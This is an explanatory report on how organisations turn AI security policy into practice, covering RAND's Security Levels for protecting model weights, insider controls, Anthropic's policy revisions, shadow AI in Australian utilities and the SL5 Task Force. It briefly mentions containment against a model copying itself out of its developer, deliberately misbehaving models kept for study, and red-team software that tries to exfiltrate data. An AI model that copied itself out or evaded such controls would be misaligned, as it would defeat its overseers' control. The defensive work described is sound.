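# Organisational models for turning AI security policy into working practice

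## What an AI security policy asks for, and who has to act on it

AI security is the protection of AI systems, and the assets behind them, against theft, tampering and misuse. It is a branch of computer security, and most of its tools (encryption, access control, guarded buildings, background checks) are older than the AI industry. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have the most to lose because they build AI models at or near the highest current capability. Many of them have published an AI security policy, a written statement of how the company must protect its AI systems and related assets. Governments write such policies too. Putting a policy into effect takes far longer than writing it, because it requires buying hardware, vetting staff, changing how researchers work and testing whether the protections work. The implementation gap is the difference between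 what a security policy requires and what is in operation. People have proposed or built quite different organisations to close it.

Security is a separate job from making a model behave well. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent shapes what it does for its users, while security controls who can use, copy or alter it. Good behaviour still depends on security, because a thief who copies a model can retrain it to stop refusing, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights.

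### What there is to protect

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it. They get most of the attention, for reasons that RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, laid out in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief pays only for running the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per 750 words or so. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because they fill terabytes, which makes a copy slow to smuggle out, and few people who work with a model need to read them. Even so, RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

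Research secrets are harder to protect because researchers carry them in their memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, examines the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique can be worth a great deal. It may also be simple enough to explain in a short conversation or pick up from a glance at a screen. The people consulted for the study rated careless talk and other human failings as highly usable routes even for the weakest attackers.

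For training data and deployed systems, tampering is a greater worry than copying. Much training data comes from public sources, so keeping it secret matters less than making sure no one has altered it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft, and gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in peacetime for use in a war.

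### The steps from policy to practice

An AI security policy sets a goal. Company leaders write most of these policies, and legislatures and ministries write the rest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that by December 2025 twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models, and eleven of these covered the security of model weights. The policies usually commit a company to a stated level of protection once a model has a given dangerous capability. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework of this general kind.

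A standard is an agreed document that turns the goal into requirements by setting out which controls or results a company must have. Standards typically come from a public technical body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an international one, or an industry council. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied how American industries from nuclear power to payment cards set standards, and found that these vary mainly in how much choice they leave to companies. A prescriptive standard might require a fence around every site that holds dangerous chemicals, which makes little sense for one laboratory on an open university campus. An outcome-based standard would require only that outsiders cannot get in and let the university choose the method, but somebody competent would then have to judge whether that method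 is good enough.

A control is a single protective measure. It can be physical, such as a lock, procedural, such as a rule that two people must approve a change, or technical, such as a chip that will not release a key. The company's engineers and managers put controls in place, with help from suppliers.

Verification means checking that a required control exists and works. In self-attestation, the company signs a statement about its own controls. In a third-party audit, an outside assessor checks them, and in some industries government inspectors do. Enforcement is what follows a failure. Mitch and colleagues found that its three main forms are penalties, the loss of a licence or contract, and public exposure.

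One organisation can do several of these jobs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets requirements for nuclear power plants, licenses the operators and inspects them. In the electricity industry, the operators' association drafted the security standards, and the federal government later approved them and made them mandatory. Both arrangements cover every step, whereas a frontier developer's voluntary policy often covers the goal and some of the controls, and leaves the checking and the penalty to the developer.

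### RAND's five Security Levels

A promise of "strong security" doesn't help an engineer unless it specifies how strong. RAND defines five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system can probably stop from stealing model weights.

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and six government information-security specialists. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. They then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. These range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover. The great majority have precedents. Some are cheap; for example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device sells for $180.

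The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary defences. Broadly, a countermeasure enters the scale at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks, with adjustments after further rounds of expert comment. The experts judged eight of the 38 routes infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Those eight routes are a large part of why SL4 and SL5 contain measures that an ordinary company has no reason to adopt.

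| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers making wholly untargeted attempts | Multifactor login, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
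| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on a fully isolated network or in special tamper-proof devices, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything below it. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed.

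"SL4" can mean either an outcome, in which state hackers usually fail, or RAND's list of measures, its best estimate of the minimum needed to produce that outcome. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that has implemented the SL4 list has therefore done what a panel of informed people thought sensible in 2024, but it has not shown that state hackers will usually fail. RAND described the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It also judged SL5 out of reach at the time because it needed equipment that nobody had yet built.

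The scale covers only the theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since made a parallel scale for research secrets, with 44 attack vectors, and they call the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 to keep the two apart. Most people still use "SL" for the weight levels.

### One goal, worked through

One policy goal might be to "prevent state attackers from copying model weights". The head of security at a frontier developer must first ask which state operations this covers, since routine ones point to SL4 and top-priority ones to SL5. If the company settles on SL4, it faces dozens of entries on RAND's list for that level. Three of them show who has to do the work.

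**A hardware limit on output.** The company keeps the weights in a protected setup, which may be one machine or a whole data centre, with connections too slow to carry the weights out in any useful time. RAND suggests that no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights should be able to leave in a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, so a full copy would take 20 years. But a thief may not need a full copy. A version compressed to four bits per weight still works decently, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself, so RAND advises setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. That lowers the limit to about 160 bytes a second, or fewer than 30 words of English a second. Such a low limit explains why RAND's experts argued so hotly about this control. Some were sure it would hardly affect legitimate use,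 and others were sure it would cripple it.

The developer's data-centre engineers would have to install the limit, and its product managers would have to work within it. If the company rents its computers, the cloud provider has to agree to a physically separate setup, and RAND doubted that standard cloud service could offer one. NIST also has a role, because when Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's measures with existing standards in 2025, output limits were among the measures that no standard covered. Attempts to beat the limit would provide the evidence that it works. RAND wants software inside the protected setup that constantly tries to copy itself to an outside address, and a human team that starts at the server and looks for any way to get data out.

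**Confidential computing.** Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing confines the decrypted weights to a sealed area of the chip, which holds the key and runs only code audited and signed in advance. That code can return the model's answer but not the weights. The developer depends on its chip maker for this protection. In 2024 the versions available for AI chips did not protect against an attacker with physical access. By 2025 the technology was reaching new chips, but nobody had run it at the scale of frontier training. Nevo recommends that the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA pay for better versions, and that either the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) or the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation get a test site for attacking the hardware.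 A developer could then offer as proof an audit showing that the signed code has no way to output weights or keys, and a test in which specialists with physical access to the chip failed to extract them.

**Control of insiders.** A state that cannot break in can recruit someone who already has access. RAND's lists allow at most 100 people to have output-limited access, 50 to have direct access on an isolated network and 20 to have the power to make copies. At SL4, those with direct access also go through vetting and monitoring modelled on the US military's programme for people who handle nuclear weapons. This work falls to the personnel department, the company's lawyers and every research manager who has to tell a colleague that their access is ending. Nevo would ask CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to design the screening, and notes that employment law may need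 to change first. To test these controls, the company can give a hired attack team an employee's login and see how far it gets, or stage a suspicious approach to staff and count how many report it. Reporting matters because people had noticed something wrong before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of the convictions for employee data theft that a US defence department study examined.

All these tests are limited by the attacker's skill, because a weak attacker's failure shows little about how a stronger one would do. RAND therefore wants the outside testers at SL4 to have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Nevo goes further and proposes quarterly exercises led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA, using break-ins and secret software flaws that commercial testers cannot match. The absence of known thefts would be a poor substitute for such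 tests, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Meeting this goal requires engineers, lawyers, a cloud company, a chip maker and several government agencies, but the developer can give orders only to its own staff. The agency roles in Nevo's plan are proposals. At SL5 the developer depends on others even more, and Thiergart argues that no developer can reach that level without the rest of the industry and the government.

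### Four kinds of organisation

Four kinds of organisation might coordinate this work, and they differ in who writes the rules, who helps carry them out, who checks and who can punish. A combined body writes security policy or standards and also helps build, test or install the measures. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, aims to do this. A standards institute, such as NIST, develops standards, tests and guidance under a public mandate, but leaves companies to install the controls and usually has no power to punish. An industry practice group, such as the Frontier Model Forum, is a voluntary association whose members share methods, write guidance and largely check themselves. Bodies that certify or compel are either government regulators or self-regulatory organisations, which an industry funds to set binding rules for its members and discipline them. These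 bodies check from outside, or accredit others to do so, and can impose a fine or withdraw a certificate or licence.

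## Why AI security policies stall before they reach practice

The kind of organisation that could close the implementation gap depends on what is causing it. A company that fears falling behind its rivals needs different help from one that can't find the engineers. Political scientists found much the same problem in public programmes half a century ago, and their best-known study of it is a good place to start.

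### Seventy agreements

In the 1960s the US Economic Development Administration set out to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. It planned to pay for a hangar and a terminal, and expected the company leasing the terminal to expand and hire. The project had money, willing local partners and hardly any open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened, as O'Toole recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011). In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky found only ordinary causes. A great many people had to give their approval and then stick to what they had agreed.

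Pressman and Wildavsky use arithmetic to show how a programme that depends on many agreements can fail even when each one is likely. If a programme needs 70 separate agreements, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of securing all 70 is about 3 per cent (0.95^70). At 99 per cent each, the chance is still only about half. For a 90 per cent chance overall, each agreement would have to be about 99.85 per cent certain.

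The calculation assumes that the agreements are independent and that organisers get no second attempts. Bowen challenged both assumptions in 1982. If organisers may ask once more after each refusal, at the same odds, the overall chance rises from 3 per cent to 84 per cent. They can also bundle the approvals into packages. With ten packages at 95 per cent each, the chance that all succeed is 60 per cent. Early agreements may make later ones more likely, and organisers can trim the policy so that it needs fewer. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case. The 3 per cent figure therefore illustrates how small risks multiply, but it would make a poor forecast.

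AI security still poses a similar problem, because a developer aiming for SL4 needs the cooperation of many people inside and outside the company. The developer can use Bowen's tactics, but they take time. Asking a research manager twice might take a week. If a chip maker declines to build a feature, the next chance may not come until the next generation of chips.

### Where frontier developers stand

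*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the models that AI companies use internally, estimates that frontier developers are at roughly SL3, a level that isn't meant to stop attacks by states. The essay supports this estimate with company documents and reported incidents but doesn't assess each control on RAND's list, so the figure is an informed judgement rather than an audit result.

Some controls are ahead of that level. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes an SL4 control that lets computers run only approved software. The company also limits how much data can leave its network. RAND's version is built into hardware, which makes it harder for an intruder to switch off, so the essay counts Anthropic's limit as progress towards SL4. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI is taking similar steps, though less detail is public.

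Three incidents suggest that SL3 would be a generous description of Anthropic's security as a whole. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. The month before, a badly configured website system had revealed information about the model early, and the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become public by mistake. These incidents don't refute the SL3 estimate, because RAND's scale covers only the theft of weights and no weights were stolen in any of them.

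The main risk the essay describes comes from models that are never released to the public. Developers keep versions without the usual refusals for testing, and they deliberately train some models to misbehave so that researchers can study them. These models would be especially useful to a thief. Company policies tend to require stronger security when an evaluation finds a dangerous capability, but a small internal variant may never be evaluated. In that case, the company can comply fully with its policy while giving a dangerous model only ordinary protection.

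### Competition and the cost of going first

Tighter security slows a developer's research and delays its products, while most of the people it protects are outside the company. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes this as a public-goods problem, in which each company has a reason to wait for the others because the benefits are spread widely and the burden falls on a few. Mengesha is writing about preparing for failures of prevention, and the argument applies only partly to theft, because model weights are valuable property that a developer has selfish reasons to guard. The developer has much less commercial reason to pay for the last and most expensive layers of security, which protect the public from what a hostile state or a terrorist might do with a stolen model.

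Uncertainty makes waiting more tempting. Mengesha cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players don't know how much money is needed, contributions collapse, even among those who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. AI developers face similar uncertainty, since they disagree about which capabilities would make a theft catastrophic and can't be sure how their rivals would respond.

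Mengesha notes that Anthropic's own policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. The clause makes sense for a company that would otherwise fall behind without benefiting anyone. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the level of safeguards for all of them.

Documented cases of a developer dropping a particular security control because of a rival are harder to find. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argues that competitive pressure takes over as companies approach human-level AI. Its examples include a Google DeepMind safety report that came out weeks after the model, and a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. These examples show companies rushing, which probably affects security work too, but they are indirect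 evidence because both concern safety testing.

AI security policies probably stall because time and researchers' patience are scarce, rather than because companies lack money. As in Oakland, the funds exist: investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the companies have spent the capital mainly on computing. Researchers have to work under the new rules and can usually find a job elsewhere. The essay recommends that companies survey their staff before redesigning their workplaces, on the grounds that proposals which ignore the demands on staff time and patience will produce more inertia.

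### Goals with no agreed standard beneath them

Even a company willing to pay for security has to know what to buy. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires at least ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development. The policy describes that security only as protection against theft by state-level attackers and leaves the details of the ASL-4 standards to a future update, so an engineer can't use it to decide what equipment to order.

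OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar gap. It requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach its "Critical" level, whether or not the company releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises this requirement but calls the details and timetable of the safeguards "either vague or missing entirely". Public standards would not have filled the gap, since none that Mitch and colleagues examined covered output limits.

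Vagueness also suits the people writing the policy. Precise triggers take a lot of work to set, and Mengesha points out that a trigger that goes off too easily loses credibility and leads people to press the company to relax it, while one that goes off too late lets harm build up first. A precise trigger also limits managers' options and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. So a company may prefer loose wording even when its leaders want good security.

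The guidance that exists isn't always compatible. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels (ASLs), OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and RAND has Security Levels (SLs). SL3 and ASL-3 are easy to confuse, but SL3 is meant to stop disloyal employees, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated ones, so a supplier that built to ASL-3 could fail SL3.

For companies that run power grids or water systems, security advice can conflict with the duty to keep the service running. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on the security of advanced AI in critical infrastructure and found that much of it assumes offline tests and models that defenders can inspect. Operators have decades-old equipment, short windows for testing and AI models that their vendors keep closed. They can hardly take a grid's control system offline to follow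 a test procedure. Thapa and colleagues judged that general frameworks offer limited guidance on these problems.

### One commitment, from text to practice

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is a useful case because the company has published so much about it. The Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 requires ASL-3 security for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The standard is meant to make the company "highly protected against non-state attackers" who want to steal model weights.

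In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding description of its security plans, with 17 groups of controls. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and only with a colleague's approval. Fake weights would serve as bait for intruders, and specialists would sweep offices for listening devices. Many of the measures were already in place. The same update rewrote the policy, and critics noticed that its scope had shrunk. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes a change from "containment", which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company, to security against theft alone. It also concedes that the old policy hadn't really required containment at ASL-3.

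A more awkward change came on 14 May 2025, when version 2.2 amended a footnote so that the standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. About a week after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

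In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment a minor revision. Critics replied that a company shouldn't weaken a standard just before it has to meet it. They said the exclusion covered employees with any access to systems that process weights, and that outsiders couldn't tell how many people that was. The earlier wording committed the company to guarding against a skilled employee who planned to sell the weights to a criminal gang, but that employee could be out of scope under the new wording.

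Anthropic had reasonable grounds for revising its standard, but they don't explain why the revision had to come in the week or so before the company declared that it had met the standard. A clever insider with legitimate access is among the hardest attackers to stop, and openly excluding such insiders from the standard is better than making a promise the company can't keep. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also explains that the company began work on the standard before any model needed it, because it expected that models in the near future might. The policy holds that safeguards should be in proportion to the risk and that nobody can fix in advance what far more capable models will require. However, nobody outside Anthropic's own structure had to agree to the revision. Under the rules quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the chief executive and the Responsible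 Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* relays the company's own assessment that the policy still sped up work on ASL-3 safeguards and encouraged other developers to adopt similar frameworks. Anthropic also admitted that it had trouble telling when a model had crossed a threshold. That matters for security because crossing the threshold triggers the security work.

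Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* explains that the new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now sets security goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, publicly grades its progress against them, and estimates the danger from its models in regular Risk Reports. An update in April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the authority to ask for outside review of those reports. *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomes the roadmap and adds that it shows how far Anthropic's present security is from where the company wants it to be in about a year. The embarrassment of missing a roadmap goal puts some pressure on the company, but less than a rule against deploying the model would.

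Another update that April made clear that Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. A pause would give rivals time to advance. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months. If a developer delayed a training run by six weeks to improve its security, it would lose about a third of that period.

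### Owners, skills and lead times

Even a willing company with a clear goal has to make someone responsible for security, which is hard because much of it belongs to the organisation as a whole. Brundage, in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, gives the examples of how fast a company patches its software, even when the updates annoy people, and whether staff can open work accounts on their own phones. A poor choice on either could let someone steal the model's weights, and neither is up to the team that built the model. Brundage concludes that outsiders should put more effort into checking whether companies follow their own policies, and less into examining each new system.

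The more detailed evidence on ownership comes from ordinary organisations that use AI. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, reviewed the literature on government bodies and sorted the causes of failure into ten types. In one, which they call the governance vacuum, IT, cybersecurity, legal and procurement departments each have a formal remit, but none covers employees' everyday use of AI tools, so no department is accountable when something leaks. They haven't yet tested their typology with interviews or case studies, so it shows which mechanisms are plausible but not how common each one is.

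Another cause Salahuddin and colleagues identify is that an employee can start using a chatbot in minutes, while a government body needs months or years to write a rule about it. By the time the British Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to put sensitive data into such tools, they were already in wide use across the civil service. The researchers also checked five well-known frameworks, including NIST's cybersecurity and AI frameworks, and found none that dealt with unapproved AI use in enough operational detail for a public body. COBIT, a framework for managing corporate IT, assumes that technology decisions pass through formal channels, which a clerk with a free chatbot account bypasses.

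*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 executives and managers at 27 organisations in Australia that provide communications, energy or water. The interviews took place from December 2025 to April 2026 and covered "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. These organisations are closely regulated and have legal duties to manage security risks.

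All but one of the 27 reported that shadow AI was common. Some interviewees guessed that 80 or 90 per cent of staff used it, and one admitted using it to write a technical report. Most of the use was for mundane tasks, such as drafting documents, looking up regulations and helping with code, and nobody had seen unapproved AI agents acting on their own. But staff had pasted engineering drawings, confidential business information and some personal data into public chatbots. At one organisation, software that monitors for data leaks raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. These alerts don't necessarily indicate breaches, and the interviewees described the known incidents as minor.

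These are managers' impressions, and managers can't see everything. The one organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early, which may have stopped their use or just moved it to personal phones. Several interviewees at other organisations feared that blocking would have the latter effect. Many organisations therefore preferred to watch what people did, talk to them about it and provide an approved tool, most often Microsoft Copilot. Even then, some staff kept using public tools when they found the approved one lacking.

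Staff explained, or their managers explained for them, that the tools saved time, were free or cheap, and were already on everyone's phone. These reasons have little to do with defiance. Senior leaders promoted AI while the rules lagged behind, and employees took the enthusiasm as permission. This is an ordinary case of conflicting guidance, in which the policy forbids what the boss seems to encourage.

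Procurement made things worse. Some of the organisations planned their spending in four- or five-year cycles, so they had no budget for tools they hadn't foreseen. Vendors also switched on AI features in software that customers had approved years earlier, and security teams found out afterwards. Salahuddin and colleagues describe the same weakness in government purchasing, where buyers consider cost and the vendor's stability but don't ask what happens to the data users type in.

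Skilled staff are also scarce. Two industry surveys cited by Salahuddin and colleagues found that 67 per cent of organisations lacked enough security staff and that 66 per cent of security monitoring teams couldn't keep up with their alerts. The Australian organisations relied on consultants for AI expertise. Frontier developers can outbid almost anyone for talent, but many of the people these developers need most, such as the experienced testers RAND calls for at SL4, work for governments.

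Lead times also slow frontier developers, but where a power company waits for a budget, a developer may be waiting for equipment that doesn't exist yet, as RAND found for SL5. Anthropic's data limits fit this pattern. A company can set a limit in its network with the equipment it has, but a hardware limit requires choosing, installing and testing new devices.

The Australian interviews showed that people work around a control that gets in their way unless they have a decent alternative, and the same applies at frontier developers. Anthropic seems to have expected this, because its 2024 plan promised researchers convenient tools for working without direct access to the weights.

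### When better AI makes a firm hold back

Poor controls also have a price for the firms that use AI. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, built an economic model of a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. The firm's profit is:

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here α is how widely the firm deploys AI, θ is how capable the AI is, and μ is how well the firm has organised itself to use it. The term α²/2 is the cost of reorganising work. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with d, the spending on monitoring and defence. The damage from a breach is λαθ, where λ is how badly a breach spreads. Good containment, such as separate data stores and narrow permissions, reduces λ.

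The damage term includes capability because of Choi's key assumption that a firm with immature controls gives a more capable system more data and authority to get the most out of it. An attacker who takes over such a system can therefore do more harm.

For any level of deployment, the firm should spend on defence until the last dollar saves exactly a dollar of expected losses. When λθ is greater than 1, that makes the best d equal to α(√(λθ) − 1). Putting this back into the profit formula gives the best level of deployment:

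α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Without any risk of a breach, the answer would be θ + μ. The shortfall, 2√(λθ) − 1, grows with both the capability of the AI and the damage a breach can do. And as long as θ is smaller than λ, an improvement in capability raises the security burden faster than it raises productivity, so the firm does best to deploy less. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. With μ set at 5, the formula gives these values:

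| AI capability (θ) | Best deployment with weak containment (λ = 4) | Best deployment with good containment (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |

When containment is weak, a firm cuts its use of AI by a third after a fourfold improvement in the AI, and returns to its original level only once the AI is much more capable. If containment is good, the firm uses AI more widely with every improvement. Containment work therefore recovers part of its cost, which is a better argument to put to a chief executive than a list of threats.

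This argument depends on the assumption that capability and authority rise together. If a firm can use a better model without giving it more access, the paradox disappears. Choi cites an IBM survey in which 97 per cent of organisations with AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls, and a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 per cent gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. Choi accepts that these figures are consistent with the assumption but don't establish it.

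The model also assumes that a firm weighs its own losses correctly. Breaches hurt customers, suppliers and the public too, and a firm that ignores those losses will deploy AI more widely than is good for everyone else. Security that mainly protects other people is what these firms, like frontier developers, have least reason to buy.

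## The case for one body that writes policy and helps carry it out

Anthropic's policy left the details of its ASL-4 security standard to a future update, and no outside organisation was responsible for working them out. A combined body takes on such work. Because its staff also help to build what they require, they learn first-hand whether a requirement can work.

Supporters of combining the two jobs think it produces better rules. Someone who writes a limit on outgoing data and then has to apply it to a running server soon learns whether researchers can work within it, and can change the number before a company spends money on it. Someone who only writes the rules may not hear of the problem for years. The design doesn't seem to have a single inventor, but its fullest example is the SL5 Task Force. *Lisa Thiergart*, the Foresight Institute's profile of the task force's leader, describes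 the group's work this way: "We write standards, create PoCs and advise AI labs". A PoC, or proof of concept, is a small working version that shows an idea is feasible. Thiergart has also urged outsiders to work on what the companies' own security leads say they need.

Supporters also want to bring together people who otherwise wait for each other to act. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), chief executive Philip Reiner recalls a crisis exercise in July 2025 that went badly. It involved leaders from AI companies and former senior officials. The industry side expected the government side to know how to use powerful AI tools decisively, and the government side answered that industry had the expertise. Reiner's organisation is funded to bridge that divide, so his account is hardly neutral evidence. But it fits the problem of SL4 and SL5, where no company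 can give orders to everyone whose help it needs.

### The Security Level 5 Task Force

The Task Force started in March 2025 inside the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit think tank, with support from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Thiergart and Reiner led it together. In May 2025 Thiergart said it had around 40 people. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives about 50, and the annual report gives more than 100 by the end of the year. The group evidently grew, though the counts may not cover the same people.

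Participants work in two tracks. The executive track identifies obstacles and steers the work. Its members are decision-makers from AI companies, national security leaders, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and government representatives. The technical track consists of security engineers and researchers, and has working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

The Task Force wants American frontier developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, which its members call "optionality". It doesn't ask any company to adopt SL5 now. The target varies slightly between documents. The Institute for Security and Technology's staff biography *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three months, while the group's 2026 standard gives six months, with the option in place by 2028 or 2029. In every version, companies make the slow preparations first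 so that they can move quickly once they have a model that a hostile state would make a top priority.

Thiergart doubts that developers could copy government practice unchanged. Security clearances take too long for the industry, and many of its technical staff aren't US citizens. Dividing information into small compartments, as secret programmes do, would slow research too much. Engineers also don't want to move to the desert to live beside a data centre. Thiergart proposes reusing government methods where they can be adapted and inventing new ones where they can't.

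The project seems to have since moved out of the think tank. As of November 2026, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, described Thiergart as chief executive of Security Level 5, an "AI Security Tech Lab" she founded after her time at the institute.

### How the Task Force works

The Task Force begins by bringing people together, because the knowledge it needs is spread across different groups. Engineers at AI developers know how researchers use a model, former intelligence officials know how states attack, and companies that rent out data-centre space know how the buildings run.

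These people then describe the threat. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) imagine an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with skills years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. The attackers might try to steal a model's weights, or the research and software needed to build a similar one. They might also poison the data going into the model, or collect its outputs to train an imitation.

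The standard mainly covers a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. The authors expect that by then, a model will be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it. This assumption explains much of what follows, because a company that mainly uses its model in-house might disconnect it from the internet, which a company that depends on selling access can hardly do.

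The Task Force next identifies the gap between present practice and SL5. It starts from a strict baseline, Impact Level 6, which the US Defense Department applies to cloud services that handle secret information. Security teams can browse those requirements and the SL5 additions in an online tool, the *SL5 Control Catalog*. The Task Force also looks for gaps in the available equipment. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips can shield a model's memory from the rest of the computer, but they rely on a secure area in the computer's main processor, and Nvidia excludes physical attacks from the threats they are meant to resist. An SL5 chip would have to control its own memory and withstand physical attacks such as drilling.

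Prototyping separates a combined body from an ordinary committee. According to MATS, the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. It plans to test the components physically and measure how much an air gap (no connection to outside networks) slows researchers. Simplify's *Security Level 5*, a job-site profile and so a weak source, calls the project MoAT and puts the mock data centre at one to two megawatts, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training site uses.

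Finally, the group publishes its standard, the first version of which came out in March 2026. It is now revising the standard, writing guidance for implementing it, and working with NIST and the developers on voluntary industry standards.

The first version appeared before the mock data centre was ready, so it was based on workshops and expert review, much like a conventional standard. The main argument for the combined body, that building exposes bad rules, is still plausible but unproven. Its first serious test will come with the revision. If a requirement changes because it failed in the prototype, that will be good evidence for the combined body.

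### What the SL5 standard requires

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Many of these controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. NIST explains that an overlay selects controls from the catalogue, fills in their blanks and adds guidance for a particular use.

The catalogue's "Heterogeneity" entry shows how this works. It requires an organisation to use diverse technologies for certain components and leaves a blank for which ones. Thiergart and colleagues fill the blank with the encryption devices at the edge of each site. Every link between two sites must pass through at least two of these devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that an attacker who knows a flaw in one still has to get past the other. The data centre has to buy and maintain equipment from two suppliers. It also has twice as many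 devices that can break, and Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to keep a link running when a device shuts down.

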